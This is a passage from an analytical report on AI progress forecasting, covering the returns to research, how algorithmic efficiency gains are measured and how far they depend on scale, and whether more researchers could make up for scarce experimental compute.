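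Another challenge is that companies may still find ideas as easily as before but have more trouble profiting from them. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in Asterisk, argues this from a 2025 US Census Bureau working paper, *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, which links patents to data on US firms and their R&D spending. According to the essay, the average firm's ratio of patents to R&D spending has risen by 50 percent since 1977. The data are too noisy to establish that the ratio rose, but they don't show a fall like the one Bloom and colleagues report.

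Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Firms now produce three times as many of these per R&D dollar as in 1977. But stock market investors value the average patent less than they used to. Asterisk's explanation is that the most productive firms no longer take as much business from weaker ones, so good inventions spread less.

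Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Erdil and colleagues point out that the number of patents can change with the law. Even a breakthrough patent may also improve its technology by a smaller percentage than an older one did. Both studies could be right if companies find as many ideas per dollar as before but each idea adds a smaller percentage improvement.

If Asterisk's explanation is right, the low return for the whole economy comes partly from how markets work, and applying it to algorithmic efficiency would make AI forecasts too pessimistic. A developer can measure a better training method in its own experiments, without waiting for customers to adopt it. Weak competition also can't easily explain the result for chips, because Bloom and colleagues measured chip density directly instead of inferring it from sales.

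### How precisely anyone can measure the return

Erdil and colleagues compare several ways of estimating the return to research. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of technology by that of research effort, as in the table above. This works in a steady state but can mislead otherwise. With frequent data, researchers can instead fit the idea production function to the whole history, either by linear regression or by adding random noise to the equation and finding the values of λ and β that make the observed history most likely. With very little data, they can use Bayesian estimation, which starts from a wide range of plausible values and narrows it as far as the evidence allows.

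The method with random noise, applied first to Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy, gave a best estimate of about 0.25 for the return, close to their 0.32. But the data couldn't rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Effort and productivity had risen together so smoothly that 67 years of data contained about as much information on their separate roles as three independent observations. There are other good reasons to think that research raises productivity, but these data give little independent support for a precise value of the return.

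Erdil and colleagues had better data for Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved for years. They measured its efficiency by how much less computation a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's main testing platform. Efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing grew 23 percent, so dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4. But the full statistical fit gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

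The results differ because Stockfish was not in a steady state. With a return of 0.83, testing that grows 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. On this estimate, most of Stockfish's fast progress was temporary. Someone who relied on simple division would have expected almost three times as much progress in the long run.

Here the data do show that effort matters (p = 0.004), though Erdil and colleagues warn that progress may also affect effort, since volunteers might run more tests when the program is improving quickly. If AI developers likewise spend more when research is going well, estimates may exaggerate how much progress would slow after a cut in effort.

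Erdil and colleagues had only one overall rate of improvement for each of four other software fields, and they measured effort in each field by the number of people publishing papers in it. These fields included computer vision, which means recognising what is in images, as well as SAT solvers and linear programming, which are older tools for problems in logic and planning.

| Field | Period | Doubling time of efficiency | Return to research (median) | 90% interval |
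|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Some of the inputs are very rough. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers comes from a one-sentence claim in another paper that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. For reinforcement learning, "efficiency" means how much practice a program needs to learn a task, not how much compute.

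Forecasts vary widely across these intervals. If research effort in computer vision doubled every two years, efficiency would double about every 17 months at the median estimate, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 29 months. For reinforcement learning, the interval runs from about 7 months to more than four years. Three of the four intervals include a return of one, which matters for whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration.

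The effect of a complete stop in the growth of research effort would be even harder to forecast, because it also depends on β. For computer vision, the 90 percent interval for β runs from 0.2 to 4. If effort had stopped growing when efficiency was doubling every nine months, efficiency would have grown over the next five years by a factor of about 24 with a β of 0.2, but only by a factor of two with a β of 4. If effort had kept growing fast enough to sustain the old pace, efficiency would have grown by a factor of 100.

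Even these ranges assume that the equation is correct and that the number of authors is a good measure of effort. Older studies of idea production functions also leave the parameter uncertain. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier estimates, including a study of rich countries that estimated the parameter at 0.02 to 0.90 with one model and at 0.84 to 1.19 with another.

### Carrying the estimates over to AI

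The general finding probably applies to AI. Steady exponential progress has taken growing research effort in nearly every field that economists have examined, and Clancy found few exceptions. Using a particular number, such as 5.2 for chips or 1.4 for computer vision, takes stronger assumptions:

- AI research effort means the same thing as effort in the original study.
- The return stays the same at levels of effort and technology that nobody has yet reached.
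- People do the research, so better technology doesn't directly add researchers.

Research effort in AI is hard to measure on a comparable basis because developers spend so much on experimental compute. The computer vision estimate counts only authors. If researchers also ran more or larger experiments because compute became cheaper and budgets grew, the estimate attributes gains to authors that came partly from compute. A forecast based on it would be too optimistic if compute growth slowed while the number of researchers kept rising.

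Bloom and colleagues' method could produce a similar error. Suppose a developer triples its research budget in a year, spends all of it on compute, and gets 1.4 times as much calculation per dollar as before. If wages are unchanged, the number of effective researchers triples under this method, but the developer has 4.2 times as much compute. An analyst who used the tripling to measure growth in research input would estimate a return about 1.3 times too high.

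Other ways of counting effort in AI have the opposite problem:

| Measure of effort | Problem | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers or authors only | leaves out experimental compute, which may have grown faster | too high |
| Research budget divided by wages | misses the falling price of calculation | too high |
| Staff of a few leading companies | started from almost nothing, while outsiders also contributed | too low |
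| Research budget with no adjustment for prices | counts higher salaries and chip rents as extra research | too low |

For a given growth in effort, an estimate that is too high leads to a forecast of progress that is too fast, and one that is too low leads to a forecast that is too slow. The same study can contain several of these errors, so its overall bias could go either way.

It is also doubtful that the return will stay stable. Research effort in chips grew 18-fold in 43 years. If effort in AI tripled every year, it would grow that much in less than three years and then exceed the range of the chip data. If researchers had already found most of the easy improvements, the return would fall, and forecasts based on the old value would predict progress that is too fast. A new approach could instead raise the return. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a small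 neural network, a jump that would have been hard to predict from earlier data.

Whether these findings apply to AI also depends on why research productivity is falling. Clancy notes that the cause might be the nature of the research problems or changes in the institutions that support research, such as an ageing scientific workforce. If institutions are the main cause, young AI companies may avoid the decline for a while, and estimates from older fields would be too pessimistic for AI. But new companies will face the same difficulty if improvements become harder to find.

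Studies of research productivity assume that people do the research, which is already partly false because developers now give some research tasks to AI agents. In the older fields, effort could grow only as fast as companies and governments could pay for more people and equipment. If AI systems can replace researchers, effort could keep growing after hiring slows, and forecasts based only on human researchers would predict progress that is too slow. Counting AI systems might overstate the gain, because they need compute and many copies of the same model may try the same things. The studies have no data on AI systems that do research, so they can't show how large the effect will be.

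Research effort would also be harder to measure if AI systems did some of the research. If the cost of a given level of AI capability falls at least fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a fixed budget buys at least five times as much AI work each year as the year before. But dividing that budget by an unchanged human wage would show no growth in research effort, and a forecaster who relied on that figure would predict a slowdown too early.

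## How algorithmic gains are measured, and how far they depend on compute

Estimating the return to AI research requires growth rates for both algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth range from about 1.6x to 10x a year, partly because they cover different things and partly because the method has a large margin of error. Recent experiments suggest that much of the gain came from methods that help only as compute grows. If so, a slowdown in compute growth would slow AI progress both directly and by reducing algorithmic gains.

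### Working out the residual

Algorithmic efficiency is usually a residual, the part of a capability gain that added compute doesn't explain. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a rough calculation. Cunningham and colleagues find that across models the score rises about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows 2.7-fold, which is 15 points for every tenfold increase. The best models have gained about 15 points a year, so effective compute must have grown about tenfold a year. If training compute grew fourfold, algorithms supplied the remaining factor:

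growth in algorithmic efficiency = 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5x a year

Any error in the estimated growth of compute changes this answer. If training compute really grew only threefold, the same arithmetic gives 3.3x for algorithms, and if it grew fivefold, 2x. Outsiders know least about models released since 2024. If the newest model used twice as much compute as they think, a comparison with the previous year's model gives 2.5x for algorithms when the true figure is 1.25x. The same error matters less in a comparison over four years, where the true rate would be 2.1x a year. An error that doubles the compute estimate for every model has no effect on the rate.

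The assumed effect of compute matters just as much. If a tenfold increase in compute added 12 points on the index instead of 15, the residual would be 4.4x a year, and if it added 18, the residual would be 1.7x.

Another method avoids this assumption by holding capability fixed and measuring how its cost falls. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reports that nanochat, his program for training small language models, can now produce a model that scores higher than GPT-2 on the same set of tests for about $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5x a year, but it includes cheaper hardware. If calculation per dollar grew 1.4-fold a year, hardware accounts for a factor of about 10.5. The remaining factor of 57, or 1.8x a year, comes from better algorithms and data. Cunningham and colleagues give a 700-fold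 gain for matching GPT-2, which is 12 times that remaining factor. They judge the match by how well a model predicts text, not by tests, but the gap is so wide that their figure may still include some hardware gains.

### Rates from 1.6x to 10x a year

Forecasters most often use the figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of past models and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given result fell about threefold each year. Cunningham and colleagues use this rate to calculate whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. They also cite estimates for the whole training process of 3.5x from Whitfill and colleagues and 10x from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The benchmark study behind the ECI put the rate at about 6x, with a very wide range.

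Two experiments that trained small models gave lower rates for pretraining. They are reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh | pretraining of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6x |
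| Gundlach and colleagues | pretraining, extrapolated to large models, 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | whole training process | 3.5x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | benchmark scores | about 6x |
| Epoch AI | whole training process | 10x |

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have also published a higher estimate for "catch-up" progress. This is the yearly fall in the compute a developer needs to match an existing model. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because a follower knows the target is reachable and may be able to learn from the leader's outputs.

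The estimates may differ largely because they count different things. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run. A one-time gain of that size, spread over two years, would raise the rate from 3x a year to about 9.5x. The rate would then fall back unless another such change followed. A forecaster who extends a recent figure of 10x a year for five years is therefore assuming several more changes as large as the move to reasoning models.

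Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind these estimates could change some of the estimates by close to a factor of ten.

A higher estimated rate of algorithmic progress doesn't mean that models improved faster, because all the estimates are meant to account for the same record. If algorithms improved 10x a year and training compute grew fourfold, effective compute grew 40-fold for the same gain of 15 ECI points. A tenfold increase in effective compute would then be worth about 9 points rather than 15. The choice of rate matters most when compute growth changes. If training compute stopped growing but algorithmic efficiency kept improving, effective compute would double every 7.6 months at 3x a year and every 3.6 months at 10x.

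### What small training runs can and can't explain

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. If many separate improvements were responsible, researchers should be able to remove them one at a time and see the gain disappear.

The researchers started with a small transformer, the type of network used in nearly all of today's language models. They replaced one modern part at a time with an older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the modern parts had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5, and only a few came close to 2. Multiplying all the separate savings, including the one from replacing the older LSTM network, gives 21.7x. But when the researchers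 tested all the changes together, the saving was only 7.9x, because the improvements partly overlapped. Adding other researchers' estimates for the parts they couldn't test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76x. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

The next experiments looked for the missing gains in scale. The team trained LSTMs, transformers built to a recipe close to the original one of 2017, and modern transformers, each at a range of sizes. They fitted the results with the equation

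prediction error above the minimum = a × compute^(−α)

The minimum is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. A larger α means that extra compute reduces the rest of the error faster. They found α = 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The curves for the two transformers are nearly parallel, so the changes made since 2017 reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale. The LSTM falls further behind as scale increases. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the modern transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

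Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023:

| Change | Saving at 2023 scale | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352x | yes |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7x | yes |
| All other changes | 2.6x | no |
| Total | about 3,360x | |

The second row comes from an analysis of published formulas, not from new training runs. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on a larger model and relatively little on more text. A 2022 study from Google's DeepMind, known as Chinchilla, found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes more compute as scale increases, but it isn't clear which developers followed it.

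By this account, two changes produced 88 percent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a model with a budget of only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain may have been about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

The experiments are strong evidence that algorithmic gains depend on scale, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The largest transformers had only 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about a 100,000-fold increase in compute. If the difference between the exponents were up to a quarter smaller or larger, with the curves still fitting at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain over eleven years would be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, or 1.8x to 2.6x a year. That range includes the original 22,000x, which is 2.5x a year over the same period, so the two studies' results differ less than their totals suggest.

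The LSTMs may also have done badly because nobody has spent years learning how to scale them. Gundlach and colleagues mention a training method that researchers long thought was worse for transformers, until a later study found the right settings and nearly closed the gap. Their analysis stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

### Would algorithms stall if compute stopped growing?

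Measured algorithmic progress can continue for years without new inventions if an existing invention helps more at larger scales. For example, if a developer trains the same kind of transformer every year with steadily more compute, its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows about 63 percent a year because the gap between the two designs widens, but its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer doesn't grow at all. Gundlach and colleagues point out that someone who measures from an old baseline could therefore keep finding fast progress without any improvement over current methods.

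If compute stopped growing, efficiency would stop rising at once, but a forecaster using the first measurement would expect it to keep rising 63 percent a year. Gundlach and colleagues therefore warn that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

New inventions could still help even if compute stopped growing. If developers had had 2023 levels of compute in 2012, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer would have saved them the same factor of 352. Whether progress stalls therefore depends on how often researchers find changes that large, and the study found only one new architecture of that kind in eleven years. The changes that helped equally at every scale together gave a gain of 2.6x, or about 9 percent a year. The findings suggest that, with compute frozen, progress would be slow for long periods, with an occasional large jump. Such a jump might also be hard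 to find, since a method that helps at large scale can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two simple models that show how much could depend on this. C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. The usual model is

C = A × T

In the second model, better algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to use them:

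C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. In the example below, algorithms start well ahead and triple every year, while compute quadruples for two years and then stops growing.

| Year | T | A | C in the usual model | C in the second model | Second model's C ÷ T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 30 | 120 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 90 | 1,440 | 256 | 16 |
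| 3 | 16 | 270 | 4,320 | 256 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 810 | 12,960 | 256 | 16 |

In the usual model, capability keeps tripling after compute stops growing. In the second, it stays at 256, the square of T. The last column shows the algorithmic progress an analyst would calculate if the second model were true. It grows fourfold a year for two years, as fast as compute, and then stops, although the real A triples every year. The analyst couldn't predict the stop from the first two years of data. The unused algorithms would still be useful if compute grew again later. A rise in compute from 16 to 64 would increase capability 16-fold.

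The second model is an extreme case, in which a fourfold increase in compute raises measured efficiency fourfold. In the experiments with LSTMs and transformers, the same increase raises the transformer's advantage over the LSTM only about 1.7-fold. If all algorithmic gains grew with compute at this rate, compute growth would explain only part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress.

Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reply to the prediction of a stall. Researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because they expected more compute each year. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed budget. If compute stopped growing, they would switch to looking for those methods, as many university researchers already have, a shift economists call directed technical change.

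The nanochat result supports the reply, since people who set out to train GPT-2 cheaply achieved gains of about 1.8x a year, even after allowing for hardware. But university researchers have worked with small budgets all along, and the savings at 10¹⁶ operations were only about 20-fold, or roughly 1.3x a year. The leading developers have far more people and chips than universities, so a change in their priorities might achieve more. A compute freeze would probably slow algorithmic progress for some years, but not necessarily stop it.

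### Better data in the residual

The residual also includes gains from better training data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on random web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, chosen to raise its benchmark scores. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't cover these. A forum post of the same title quotes Millidge calling it misleading to label all gains not explained by compute "algorithmic progress". The person who posted it expects progress to slow when data runs out, between 2028 and 2031.

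Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author tested the claim directly. They took one published model recipe and one public data collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on every combination, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. With 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

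Multiplying the two savings gives 44x, but the newest recipe with the newest data saved only about 15x compared with the oldest pair. The experimenters describe the gains as mostly independent, which is roughly true of test scores, where the two effects nearly add up, but not of the compute saved. When Gundlach and his co-authors combined their improvements, the total saving was also smaller than the product of the separate ones, so estimates that multiply separate savings are probably too high.

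The two experiments are compatible, although Gundlach and colleagues credit a new architecture and Dwarkesh credits data. Dwarkesh starts in 2019, after the transformer had replaced the LSTM, and Gundlach and colleagues also found only modest savings from later changes to the transformer. They trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments couldn't detect gains from better data.

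The results for data may not carry over to large models either. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits when developers remove bad text, while a large one can absorb almost all the text and needs a large quantity of it. Dwarkesh adds that model research has mainly made very large training runs possible by preventing failures that would ruin them. Measurements of savings in small runs don't include this benefit.

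If Millidge is largely right, future "algorithmic" progress depends partly on the supply of good data. Most of the collections in the experiment are different selections from the same archive of the web, and developers can filter that archive only so far. But AI systems could run many of the tests needed to find better selections. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering gives a one-time boost, but that developers may be able to keep expanding the data they use after pretraining. They also cite the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues for a view opposite to Millidge's, that most algorithmic progress gets more out of existing data, so data need not become a limit.

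### OpenAI's perplexity figures

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published in November 2026, is the most direct public record of pretraining progress at a leading developer. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower score means better prediction. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that it kept out of training.

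| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The values in the last column are calculated using a geometric average and assuming natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure. A small improvement in a model's predictions can come with a large change in what it can do.

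Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI doing the research. The acceleration is evidence against a general limit on pretraining, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't separate the effect of research from that of compute.

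Without the compute figures, outsiders can't tell how much of a model's improvement came from better methods. A larger training run and a better method can lower perplexity by the same amount. Suppose effective compute rose 100-fold between two OpenAI models. The company could have used 50 times the compute with methods twice as efficient, or 5 times the compute with methods 20 times as efficient. If compute then stopped growing, the second case would give much more reason to expect further progress.

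Even the total rise in effective compute is uncertain, because nobody knows the lowest score that a perfect model could reach. With the exponent of 0.093 from the transformer experiments, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 represents about a 7-fold increase in effective compute if the minimum is zero, and about a 130-fold increase if it is 0.5. The exponent for OpenAI's code is probably different, which adds to the uncertainty.

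The series could stay flat while algorithms improved rapidly. If a new model matched GPT-4's score with a quarter of the compute, algorithmic efficiency would have quadrupled, but the series would show no gain. This is possible because OpenAI's training compute has not risen with every release. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, probably because OpenAI was short of time and focused on training a smaller model further after pretraining.

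The test itself could also distort the trend. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and Zvi reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Zvi doubts it. A model trained on more code would probably score better on OpenAI's code without being more capable in general. Reasoning before answering, one of the largest recent sources of improvement, doesn't lower perplexity.

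Microsoft has since reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on the same test, with the same tokenization. That is close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If both companies also published their training compute, the ratio between the two figures would show whose methods were more efficient at that level of performance.

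## What scarce compute would do to research and to capabilities

AI researchers use compute to test their ideas as well as to train finished models. If compute grew more slowly, they would run fewer or smaller experiments, and algorithms might improve more slowly too. How much more slowly depends on whether extra researchers, human or AI, can make up for the missing experiments. The first attempt to measure this in AI companies produced opposite results.

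### How much compute goes on experiments

Denain and Wu found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, like OpenAI, spend only a small part of their research compute on the final training of released models. They compared an earlier estimate for OpenAI with the spending that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public in Hong Kong.

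| Company and period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. The shares are rough, because Denain and Wu had to assume how busy the chips were and what an hour of chip time cost. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without one family of models whose training cost is especially uncertain. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final training run does, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the spending.

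A developer short of compute could protect its training runs by cutting experiments. If its total compute stayed fixed and the final training run's share rose from 10 to 50 percent, that run would get five times as much compute. Models would improve for a while, but research and all other uses would have 44 percent less compute.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity function. For research effort R, experimental compute E and researchers L, it reads:

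R = [w × E^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (s − 1) ÷ s

Here w is the weight of compute, and s is the elasticity of substitution. If the price of one input rises by one percent relative to the other, a company that minimises its costs reduces its use of that input relative to the other by s percent. The higher s is, the more easily one input can replace the other. When s is one, the formula becomes the product E^w × L^(1−w).

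Suppose the two weights are equal and a developer gets 100 times as many researchers but no extra compute. If s is 1, research effort rises tenfold, because the square root of 100 is 10. If s is 0.5, ρ is −1, and research effort is multiplied by 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100), which is only about 1.98.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the researchers | With 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
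| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |

If the elasticity is below one, research effort has a ceiling, however many researchers are added. The 0.7 in the table is an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing that sceptics have applied to AI research. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes this use. Estimates from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Forethought finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, because a developer with unlimited excellent researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop failures early and tune every part of its software. Forethought's own guess corresponds to an elasticity between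 0.83 and 1.

The economic estimates are also a poor guide to such large changes. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and over that range the elasticity hardly matters. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers multiplies research effort by 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5, by 1.41 at 1 and by 1.46 at 2. A small error in measuring the effect of a doubling could therefore change the predicted effect of a 100-fold increase in researchers from 2 times the research effort to 30 times.

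Forethought also argues that we should count experiments rather than compute, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, which need more compute as the largest runs grow. Forethought answers that the number of these near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, but that algorithmic progress did not slow.

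That is good evidence against a strict limit. It is weaker evidence that near-frontier experiments don't matter, since companies hired many more researchers over the same period, which may have hidden the harm from having fewer large experiments. The results of Gundlach and his co-authors also partly support the sceptics, since small experiments can miss methods that help mainly at large scale.

### Opposite answers from the same data

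In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database and compute prices from chip rental rates. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job adverts and salary websites.

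The method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of staff and compute that gets the research done. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company should buy more compute per employee, and the size of its response reveals the elasticity:

ln(compute per employee) = constant + s × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee would triple at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise tenfold at an elasticity of 1. Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58, which implies a 380-fold rise. If that estimate is right, researchers can replace compute very easily.

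They then repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, which they calculated by dividing experimental compute by the training compute of the company's models. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

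The two answers come from the same shift in spending from wages towards compute. Compute was getting cheaper relative to staff, and if companies spend a growing share of their budget on compute as it gets cheaper, they must be using it in place of staff. But a near-frontier experiment was getting more expensive relative to staff, because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies that spend a growing share on experiments despite the rising price probably can't do without them.

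| Data and method | Compute as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Price variation from local wages only | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as similar in all these checks, with researchers replacing compute in the middle column and depending on experiments in the right-hand one. The 0.89 doesn't quite fit that description because it is just below one, although its margin of error reaches above one. Calculating compute prices differently is thus enough to undo the finding that researchers can easily replace compute. But the practical difference may be small, since at 0.89 the ceiling on research effort would still be over 300 times the present level.

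A bigger weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute. They assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. Wu's later work with Denain suggests it is several times as large as training compute. An error in this ratio wouldn't change the estimated elasticity if it multiplied every observation by the same number. But if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

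The estimate for near-frontier experiments is less reliable. With a fixed ratio, the number of these experiments never changes, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Once the analysis adjusts for training compute, only headcount can respond to prices. The near-zero result therefore shows that headcounts hardly changed with relative prices, which is weak evidence that a shortage of experiments limits research.

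The method also fails if companies don't buy the cheapest mix. A commenter on a forum version of the paper guessed that Anthropic would do 1.5 times as much research with twice the researchers and 1.18 times as much with twice the chips, yet it spent more on chips. If that guess is right, Anthropic's spending is weak evidence of how useful each input is.

### Guesses about doubling each input

Without a reliable elasticity, forecasters can still estimate the effect of a modest change in each input. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, inferred this from spending. If a company divides its budget well between compute and staff, each input's share of the budget equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. They put compute's share of research spending at 59 to 75 percent and used 67 percent.

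The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and later surpass people at almost everything, uses another set of values. Drawing on interviews and surveys, the group's forecasters assume that ten times the experimental compute would raise research effort 2.5-fold. They assume that 100 times the human coders would only double it, though one of them raises this to threefold to allow for other kinds of staff. They treat coding labour and compute as slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, and cap the gain from extra coding labour alone at about 15-fold.

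The table shows the effect of a doubling for each of these values and for the commenter's guess about Anthropic. Its last column assumes that experimental compute triples every year while staff doubles.

| Basis | Effort with twice the compute | With twice the researchers | Compute's share of growth in research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending shares | 1.6x | 1.3x | 76% |
| Interviews and surveys | 1.3x | 1.2x | 73% |
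| Commenter's guess for Anthropic | 1.2x | 1.5x | 39% |

If experimental compute stopped growing, research effort would grow at roughly a quarter to three fifths of its former rate. Estimates based on spending shares and on surveys both give the low end, even though they differ on how useful compute is, because compute has grown faster than staff and both methods give it more weight. None of these estimates comes from observing researchers who are short of compute.

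For that reason, Ho and Whitfill call for experiments. A company could randomly assign its researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they improved its algorithms. It could also check whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would show how much researchers can do without near-frontier experiments. Ho and Whitfill concede that only a few companies have enough compute to run these tests at the frontier.

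Cunningham and colleagues also favour giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, but note that this would be expensive. They suggest using AI agents in place of the people or, cheaper still, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers' answers would improve on the guesses in the table, but would be little help in estimating the ceiling, because a doubling has much the same effect at any elasticity. Asking about a tenfold increase in researchers would be more informative, since with equal weights such an increase multiplies research effort by 1.8 at an elasticity of 0.5, by 3.2 at 1 and by 4.3 at 2.

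Theorists have not settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI systems replacing human researchers, leaves shortages of experimental and training compute to future work.

### From compute growth to time horizons

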